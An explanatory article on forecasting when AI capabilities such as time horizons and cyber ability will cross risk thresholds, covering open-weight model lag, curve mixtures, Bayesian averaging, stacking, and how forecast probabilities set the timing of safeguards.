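AISI estimates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by matching each open-weight model with the closed models that perform about as well. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the four-month-older Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks, but on the cyber ranges it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Lyptus had estimated a lag of 5.7 months for the earlier GLM-5.

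A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean that open-weight models are catching up in ability. A lag of $\ell$ months is $\ell/\tau$ doublings of the horizon, where $\tau$ is the doubling time. If we use AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months for both periods, the gap narrowed from 1.3–2.1 doublings to 0.9–1.5. If we instead use the older estimate of eight months for 2025, the gap that year was only 0.8–1.3 doublings, and it has not narrowed. In that case, the lag is shorter in months only because closed models now improve faster.

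Defenders need to know the lag in months to plan. If the same lag applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November 2026, an open-weight model of similar ability would arrive between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight developers will reproduce the jumps that began with Mythos Preview. If those jumps depended on unusually large training runs, the next lag could be longer. The estimate from narrow tasks is probably better than the one from ranges, because AISI has many such tasks but only a few ranges.

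### Why biology supports weaker extrapolation

Published data on biological risk are mostly scores on knowledge tests and include no long series of tasks timed against human experts. One of the most demanding tests, the Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025), covers practical problems in laboratory work. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored 44%.

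A forecaster can fit a sigmoid to scores on a written test, but models have already passed the obvious threshold, expert performance. The remaining rise towards 100% has no known relation to danger. Someone who knows the right answer may still lack the materials and manual skill to carry out the work, and a written test measures neither.

Scores near the ceiling also measure ability as poorly as scores near the floor, so they are of little use for estimating the rate of progress. Cyber ranges saturate too, but AISI can build a harder network within months and measure a complete attack in simulation. The equivalent in biology would be a trial with people in a laboratory, which is slow and expensive and gives one result for models that may be out of date by the time it ends.

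## Carrying uncertainty about the curve into a hazard forecast

Most forecasts of a threshold crossing come with an interval, and most of those intervals assume that one functional form is right. *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995) describes how analysts search the data for the best-fitting structure, such as a straight line or an exponential, and then calculate as if that structure were known to be true. If they choose a line, the interval allows for errors in the slope but not for the chance that the trend isn't a line. *Model Uncertainty, Data Mining and Statistical Inference* (Chatfield, 1995) argues that uncertainty about the model is probably more serious than the kinds of uncertainty statisticians usually study, and that leaving it out makes prediction intervals too narrow.

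Draper's main example is the price of oil. In 1980 a group of 43 economists and energy experts ran ten economic models under 12 scenarios. For 1986, the models' average forecast under the "reference" scenario was about \$39 a barrel, and the spread between them implied a 90% interval from \$27 to \$51. The actual price was about \$13. Governments and companies had invested an estimated \$500 billion based on forecasts like this one.

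Draper then gave every scenario a weight and added an allowance for ordinary prediction error. The central 90% of the new forecast ran from \$20 to \$92, and its 1st percentile was \$14. Averaging improved the forecast, but the true price was still just outside that range. Only about 20% of the total variance came from prediction error within a given model and scenario. The rest came about equally from disagreement between models and disagreement between scenarios.

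A second example is closer to the problem with AI trends, because the curves agreed within the range of the data and diverged outside it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had records of damage to rubber seals on 23 flights, none launched below 53°F. The forecast for launch day was 31°F. Draper compared six statistical models, and five of them fitted the flights almost identically. At 31°F, those five models' estimates of the average chance of damage to a given joint ranged from 54% to 97%. Combining the models gave twice the variance of the single model that earlier analysts had used. The risk was unacceptable on either analysis, so the decision would have been the same.

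### Mixing the curves

The remedy is to let each curve make its own forecast and then average the probabilities. If $T$ is the crossing date and curve $k$ has weight $w_k$, then

$$P(T\le t)=\sum_k w_k\,P_k(T\le t),\qquad \sum_k w_k=1$$

Statisticians call this a mixture or a linear pool. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies the same formula to the time until a weather event. Jackson, Thompson and Sharples (2009), in *Accounting for uncertainty in health economic decision models by using model averaging*, recommend averaging for medical spending decisions, where analysts had rarely formally accounted for the choice of model.

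For a quantity with a finite average, such as the logarithm of the time horizon on a fixed date, the variance of the mixture splits into two parts:

$$\sigma^2=\sum_k w_k\sigma_k^2+\sum_k w_k(\mu_k-\mu)^2$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k^2$ are the mean and variance under curve $k$, and $\mu$ is the weighted average of the means. The first sum is the uncertainty within each curve. The second is the spread of the means across curves, which a forecaster who picks one curve sets to zero.

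The example in the table uses three curves from the Bayesian reanalysis of METR's task results, along with its threshold of a one-month horizon (apparently about 720 clock hours). The probabilities are approximate readings from the published means and intervals. The last two columns mix the curves with different weights, listed in the order line, quadratic, S-curve.

| Crossed by | Straight line | Quadratic | S-curve | Weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | Weights 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 |
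|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Mid-2028 | 0.24 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| End of 2028 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| End of 2029 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

This illustration uses data from early 2026 and is not a current forecast. If a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 720 hours in April 2028, five months before the straight line's average date.

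How much each weight matters depends on the forecast date. Moving 0.1 of weight from the line to the quadratic adds six percentage points to the probability for the end of 2027 but less than two to the probability for the end of 2028. Moving 0.1 from the line to the S-curve leaves the probability for the end of 2027 unchanged but lowers the one for the end of 2028 by eight points. Two forecasters who disagree about how likely a plateau is may therefore agree about the next year.

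#### Why there is no average date

The S-curve almost never reaches the threshold, so its crossing date is infinite, and giving it any positive weight makes the mixture's average date infinite too. A forecaster can drop the S-curve and average the other curves, which gives May 2028 with weights of 0.4 and 0.3. But that average assumes the crossing happens, and it would still be May 2028 if the S-curve's weight rose from 0.3 to 0.9.

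Percentiles work better. With a weight of 0.3 on the S-curve, the mixture's probability of a crossing reaches 50% in late September 2028, and with a weight of 0.1, in early July. But high percentiles can be undefined as well. With the 0.3 weight, the probability never exceeds 70%, so there is no date by which the crossing is 80% likely. The clearest way to publish such a forecast is to give the probability of a crossing by each of several dates, along with the probability that it never happens.

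Some forecasters average the dates at each percentile instead of the probabilities at each date. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) finds that averaging dates produces better-calibrated forecasts than averaging probabilities when the component forecasts are themselves well calibrated. Averaging dates fails here because if any component has an infinite date at some percentile, the average at that percentile is also infinite.

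#### Can a mixture be too wide?

*Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) discusses how linear pools can be too spread out even when every component is well calibrated. The excess spread grows with the disagreement between the components. If the components are overconfident, however, the extra spread can correct for that, and the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) suggests that this helps explain why pooling so often works.

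AI trend forecasts are probably overconfident. The reanalysis reports that its own intervals are too narrow, and overconfidence is common elsewhere. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) reports that 95% intervals usually miss more than 5% of outcomes. In one test with neural networks fitted to airline data, errors on new data were typically about twice as large as errors on the data used for fitting, and the ratio was higher for the most complicated networks.

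### Where the weights come from

Bayesian model averaging starts with a prior probability for each curve and multiplies it by how well that curve predicted the data:

$$w_k\propto p(M_k)\,p(y\mid M_k),\qquad p(y\mid M_k)=\int p(y\mid\theta,M_k)\,p(\theta\mid M_k)\,d\theta$$

$M_k$ is the curve, $y$ the data and $\theta$ the curve's parameters. The integral averages the fit over all the parameter values that the forecaster considered possible before seeing the data, so a flexible curve scores lower when many of its possible shapes fit the data badly. If one of the candidates is true and the priors are right, this is the best method available.

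When the curves fit equally well, the weights stay at their prior values. Small differences in fit can also mislead. In the earlier example with 15 simulated measurements, converting the BIC scores to weights gives the quadratic 71% and the bent line 29%, although the bent line is the true curve.

The weights also depend on priors that seem too minor to argue about. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a parameter whose value is almost certainly between −1 and 1. Widening its prior from a scale of 10 to a scale of 100 barely changes the fitted curve, but it divides the curve's posterior odds by about ten. If the curve had started with equal odds against a single rival, its weight would fall from 50% to 9%. Someone who fits a quadratic has to choose a prior like this for its curvature.

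Bayesian averaging has a deeper problem if every candidate model is wrong, which is surely the case for AI progress. Statisticians call a problem M-closed if the true model is among the candidates. In an M-open problem, according to *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016), a true model exists but nobody can specify it. As data accumulate in such a problem, Bayesian averaging gives all the weight to the single candidate closest to the truth on the data so far. An exponential could therefore end up with all the weight, and an S-curve with none, during the years before a slowdown.

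#### Stacking

Stacking ignores the question of which curve is true and chooses the weights that would have predicted best as a group. It leaves out each observation in turn and maximises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ln\sum_k w_k\,p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_k)$$

where $y_{-i}$ is all the data except observation $i$. Yao and colleagues tested it on a regression problem with 15 relevant variables and 15 candidate models, each containing only one of them. Every model was wrong, and stacking predicted new data better than Bayesian averaging or picking a single model.

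Stacking is much less useful when the curves agree on the past. If all of them give the same probability to each left-out measurement, the inner sum is the same for any set of weights, so the data do not favour any set. In practice, the weights then depend on noise. Yao and colleagues found that stacking was unstable in very small samples, and that their estimate of out-of-sample accuracy was poor with fewer than five observations per parameter. A four-parameter curve would need 20 observations to reach that threshold, and one well-known fit to METR's data had 15 record-setting models. Leaving out one observation also tests interpolation more than forecasting, so a stacked mixture that predicts last year's measurements very well could still be useless for 2029.

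A shortcut is to turn leave-one-out scores directly into weights, but this exaggerates small differences. Applied to four nearly equal fits in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, it would give the worst fit about 1/400 of the weight of the best. Yao and colleagues reduce this problem by repeating the calculation on randomly reweighted data and averaging the results.

#### Equal weights

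Economists have often found that a simple average of forecasts outperforms one with carefully estimated weights, a result they call the forecast combination puzzle. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) notes that the best weighting schemes often adapt to the data little or not at all. The usual explanation is that estimating weights adds error. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes cases in which the estimated "optimal" weights were further from the true optimum than equal weights. *Forecast combinations* recommends the simple average when historical data are limited or the process has changed, and both conditions hold for AI trends.

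Most of that evidence concerns the squared error of single-number forecasts, which forecasters could check repeatedly. It gives weaker support for weighting curves equally when their forecasts have never been tested two or three years ahead.

Equal weighting also depends on which curves are included. Giving the line, the quadratic and the S-curve one-third each puts the probability at 0.61 by the end of 2028. Adding the reanalysis's power law, which accelerates much as the quadratic does, raises it to 0.70. The probability rises without any new evidence, because accelerating curves now have half the weight instead of a third. Bayesian averaging has the same weakness if each new curve gets a full share of the prior. In theory stacking does not, because a duplicate curve doesn't improve the combined forecast.

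Averaging forecasts from several curves cannot remove an error that all the curves share. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts from Moore's law, in which costs fall exponentially over time, with forecasts from Wright's law, in which costs fall as cumulative production grows. In the vast majority of cases, the two laws' forecast errors had the same sign and a similar size. Likewise, three curves fitted to the same software tasks will all be wrong about hacking if performance on those tasks is a poor predictor of hacking ability.

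#### Judgment about mechanisms

The remaining option is to weight the curves by how likely their causes are. The weight on acceleration, for example, would depend largely on how likely it seems that AI-driven research will compound.

Draper's weights for the oil scenarios are a simple example of how to do this. The reference case got 0.32, and each of the others got 0.08 or 0.04, depending on how many unusual conditions had to hold together. Draper also tried quite different weights and reached similar conclusions. Trying other weights is a useful check for any forecast of this kind.

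For the one-month threshold, a low weight on the S-curve seems reasonable. An unchanged exponential would reach 720 hours about 17 months after November 2026, so the plateau would have to begin before then. Under Lindy's Law, the chance of any break in the trend by then is about 15% if the trend began in 2019 and 33% if it began in 2024. Only some breaks are plateaus, so a weight of 0.1 is easier to defend than 0.3. The same reasoning would support a much higher weight for a threshold of 80,000 hours, because the exponential would take longer to reach it.

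Forecasters' judgment has often been overconfident, and they can tune the weights to get a preferred answer. But judgment is the only one of these methods that can use information from outside the trend, such as chip supply or the state of AI research. A reasonable compromise is to use the data to eliminate curves that clearly fail, weight the rest based on the mechanism behind each curve, and publish the result for several sets of weights.

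### Errors outside the set

A curve that starts with zero weight stays at zero, whatever the data show. Draper therefore recommends a broad list that includes plausible structures with very different consequences. But no list is complete, and he accepts that there is no principled way to decide how much probability to set aside for "other", or where to put it.

A forecaster can still show how much the "other" category matters. If "other" gets a weight of $w_0$ and the listed curves give a probability of $P$, the overall probability lies between $(1-w_0)P$ and $(1-w_0)P+w_0$. With $P=0.81$ and $w_0=0.1$, the range is 0.73 to 0.83.

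#### Learning from other technologies' errors

Another approach is to measure how wrong similar forecasts have been. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many industrial chemicals. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, $y$, as a random walk with a trend:

$$y_t=y_{t-1}+\mu+n_t$$

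Here $\mu$ is the average change per period and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $K$. Shocks accumulate, so a bad year moves the whole future path. A forecaster estimates the trend as $\hat\mu$ from the last $m$ changes and extends it $\tau$ periods from the latest value. The error is

$$\mathcal E=\tau(\mu-\hat\mu)+\sum_{i=t+1}^{t+\tau}n_i$$

The future shocks contribute a variance of $\tau K^2$. The estimated trend has a variance of $K^2/m$, and multiplying the trend by $\tau$ multiplies its variance by $\tau^2$. Adding the two gives

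$$\operatorname{Var}(\mathcal E)=K^2\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

with a further correction when $K$ itself is an estimate from few data. Nearby, the shocks dominate and the typical error grows as the square root of the distance. Further ahead, the error in the trend takes over and the typical error grows in proportion to the distance.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making more than 6,000 forecasts from past dates, up to 20 years ahead, each using only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but the mean squared error was about twice as large as predicted. They could match the larger errors by letting shocks persist, so that an unusually good year tends to be followed by another. The fitted persistence, $\theta=0.63$, matched the errors at nearly every horizon. Several of the technologies had changed trend abruptly, and the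 measured errors include the effects of those breaks.

To apply this to time horizons, replace log cost with the number of doublings. Suppose that shocks have a standard deviation of half a doubling per quarter and that the forecaster has ten quarters of data. The typical errors, in doublings, are:

| Distance ahead | Independent shocks | Persistent shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 2 years | 1.9 | 2.5 |
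| 3 years | 2.6 | 3.4 |

If shocks persist, the typical error in a forecast two years ahead is a factor of almost six in either direction. With errors of about that size, a forecast that starts from 27 hours in November 2026 and assumes a doubling time of 3.6 months gives about an 80% chance of passing 720 hours by the end of 2028.

Half a doubling is a guess, and the technology data suggest it may be too low. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies had larger shocks. Extending that relation to time horizons gives shocks of about 1.3 doublings per quarter and lowers the 80% to about 63%. This extrapolates far beyond the data, because horizons have been improving almost three times as fast as DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the sample. The sample also leaves out 13 technologies with no clear improvement, such as nuclear power, so it probably understates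 the risk that progress stops.

#### Simulating future breaks

A forecaster can model sudden changes in the growth rate explicitly by simulating them. Each run starts from the current horizon and growth rate, draws a random date for the next break and a new growth rate to follow it, and continues until it crosses the threshold or the forecast period ends. The share of runs that cross by a given date is the forecast probability of crossing by that date.

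As a simplified example, suppose breaks arrive once every five years on average, and each is equally likely to double the growth rate, halve it or stop growth altogether. Without a break, the horizon passes 720 hours after 17 months. A break that halves the growth rate delays the crossing beyond the end of 2028 only if it comes in the first nine months, and the probability of any break in that period is 14%. A break that stops growth prevents the crossing if it comes in the first 17 months, and the probability of any break in that period is 25%. Ignoring second breaks, the probability of not crossing by the end of 2028 is a third of 14% plus a third of 25%, or 13%, so the probability of crossing by then is 87%.

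The rate of one break in five years is also a judgment. METR's record since 2019 contains one clear break in nearly eight years. The simulation adds a forecast in which the present trend can change in either direction.

### From a crossing date to harm

The time horizon itself is rarely what people fear, so the forecaster has to pass the mixture of curves through the link function and then through an estimate of harm. Both steps are nonlinear, so averaging the curves before them can give a different result from averaging afterward. Suppose two curves have equal weight, and one predicts a horizon of 20 hours on some future date while the other predicts 2,000. On METR's success curve with a slope of 0.6, the chances of completing a 200-hour task are 20% and 80%, which average 50%. Averaging the horizons first gives 1,010 hours and a success rate of 73%. The forecaster should therefore take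 each curve through both steps before averaging the results.

In practice this means simulation. Each run picks a curve according to the weights, draws its parameters, calculates the ability on a given date, then draws a link function and a mapping from success rates to damage. Each run must use the same curve and parameters for every date and every later step.

This rule preserves uncertainty that several quantities share. In their cyber risk model, Murray and colleagues follow it by sampling all the risk factors for one expert at a time and then mixing the results across experts. Suppose there are two experts and four factors that multiply together. One expert thinks AI raises each factor by 10%, and the other thinks 60%. If each run uses a single expert throughout, the total rises 6.6-fold in half the runs. If each run picks an expert separately for every factor, that happens in only one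 run in 16. Picking separately lowers the average increase from 4.0-fold to 3.3-fold, and it lowers the probability of the worst outcomes by much more.

A forecast can also err by counting the same uncertainty more than once. The forecast errors that Farmer and Lafond measured already include the effects of past trend breaks, so simulated breaks should replace part of that spread, not add to it. A simulation in which growth can stop already includes plateaus, so it does not need a separate S-curve at full weight. An acceleration caused by AI research should be modeled either in the shape of the curve or as an explicit feedback loop, but not both.

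Some errors cancel when the threshold is set relative to a measured horizon. Suppose METR's human times are all too long by a factor of two, and a developer sets the threshold at four times the measured horizon of a model it knows to be safe. The error doubles both the threshold and every measured horizon, so the crossing date does not change. If the threshold is instead a fixed number of real working hours, the same error moves the date by one doubling time.

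### When to act

Preparing too early wastes money and may hold back useful products. Preparing too late can mean harm that nobody is able to undo. Suppose that a month of running a safeguard before the crossing costs $a$, and a month without it after the crossing costs $b$. Waiting one more month saves $a$ if the threshold is still ahead and loses $b$ if it has passed. The safeguard should therefore be in place once

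$$P(T\le t)=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

If being late is nine times as costly as being early, that probability is 10%. These are the results for the curves in the reanalysis:

| Weights (line, quadratic, S-curve) | Probability by end of 2028 | Date when probability reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 81% | August 2027 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 63% | September 2027 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 36% | November 2027 |
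| 1, 0, 0 | 83% | May 2028 |

The three mixtures give widely different probabilities for the end of 2028, but their deadlines fall within about three months of one another. The straight line alone gives the highest probability for that date and the latest deadline, because it leaves out the chance of acceleration. For a developer with these costs, whether progress will plateau matters far less than whether to give acceleration some weight.

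If the costs are instead equal, the developer waits until the probability reaches 50%. That happens in July 2028 with the first set of weights, in late September with the second, and never with the third. Arguments about a plateau therefore matter most for safeguards that are expensive to keep running and for harms that people can repair.

#### How often to test again

Developers can keep measuring rather than rely on a forecast alone. A common approach is to set a safety margin. If the threshold is $M$ times the latest model's horizon, the margin lasts for $\log_2 M$ doublings. A fourfold margin lasts for two doublings, which take 16 months at AISI's older estimate of an eight-month doubling time for cyber capability and 9.4 months at its later estimate of 4.7 months.

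Part of that time goes on responding to the result. If a safeguard takes $\ell$ months to install and the doubling time is $\tau$ months, the gap between tests can be at most

$$\tau\log_2 M-\ell$$

If installation takes four months, the gap is 12 months at the slower rate and 5.4 months at the faster one. If measurement error means the true horizon is already twice the measured one, only one of the two doublings remains, and the gap shrinks to four months at the slower rate and three weeks at the faster one.

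Averaging the two doubling times would be a mistake for the same reason as waiting for the average crossing date. At the average of 6.35 months, a fourfold margin would last 12.7 months. If the faster rate is correct, the margin would run out more than three months earlier.

Capabilities can jump from one model to the next, as AISI saw between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Testing on a calendar schedule doesn't protect against such a jump, so a developer can guard against it only by testing each new model before staff or customers use it, and preferably partway through training as well.

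### The objection that wide forecasts are useless

A mixture can be so wide that it seems useless for choosing a policy. Chatfield concedes that realistic 95% intervals may be embarrassingly wide and prefers 80% or 90% intervals. A related complaint is that someone can justify any policy by adding a frightening or reassuring curve and giving it enough weight.

Draper responds to the complaint about width by arguing that the oil forecasters' clients would have been better off with wide bands than with narrow ones that missed. That is a persuasive argument for being honest about uncertainty, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do. The table of deadlines is a better answer because a decision usually depends on one percentile, not the whole width. In that table, a wide forecast still gave a fairly precise date to prepare for.

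The complaint that mixtures can justify anything is stronger. When the data cannot separate the curves, the weights are opinions, and a figure like 0.63 looks more objective than it is. Draper advises publishing each curve's own forecast next to its weight, so that readers can substitute their own weights. Readers can also work out what weight would change the decision. The crossing has a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2027 if the quadratic has a weight of only 0.16. An opponent of early preparation then has to argue that acceleration is less than 16% likely. That is a narrower dispute than one about which curve is true, and evidence about AI-driven research bears directly on it.
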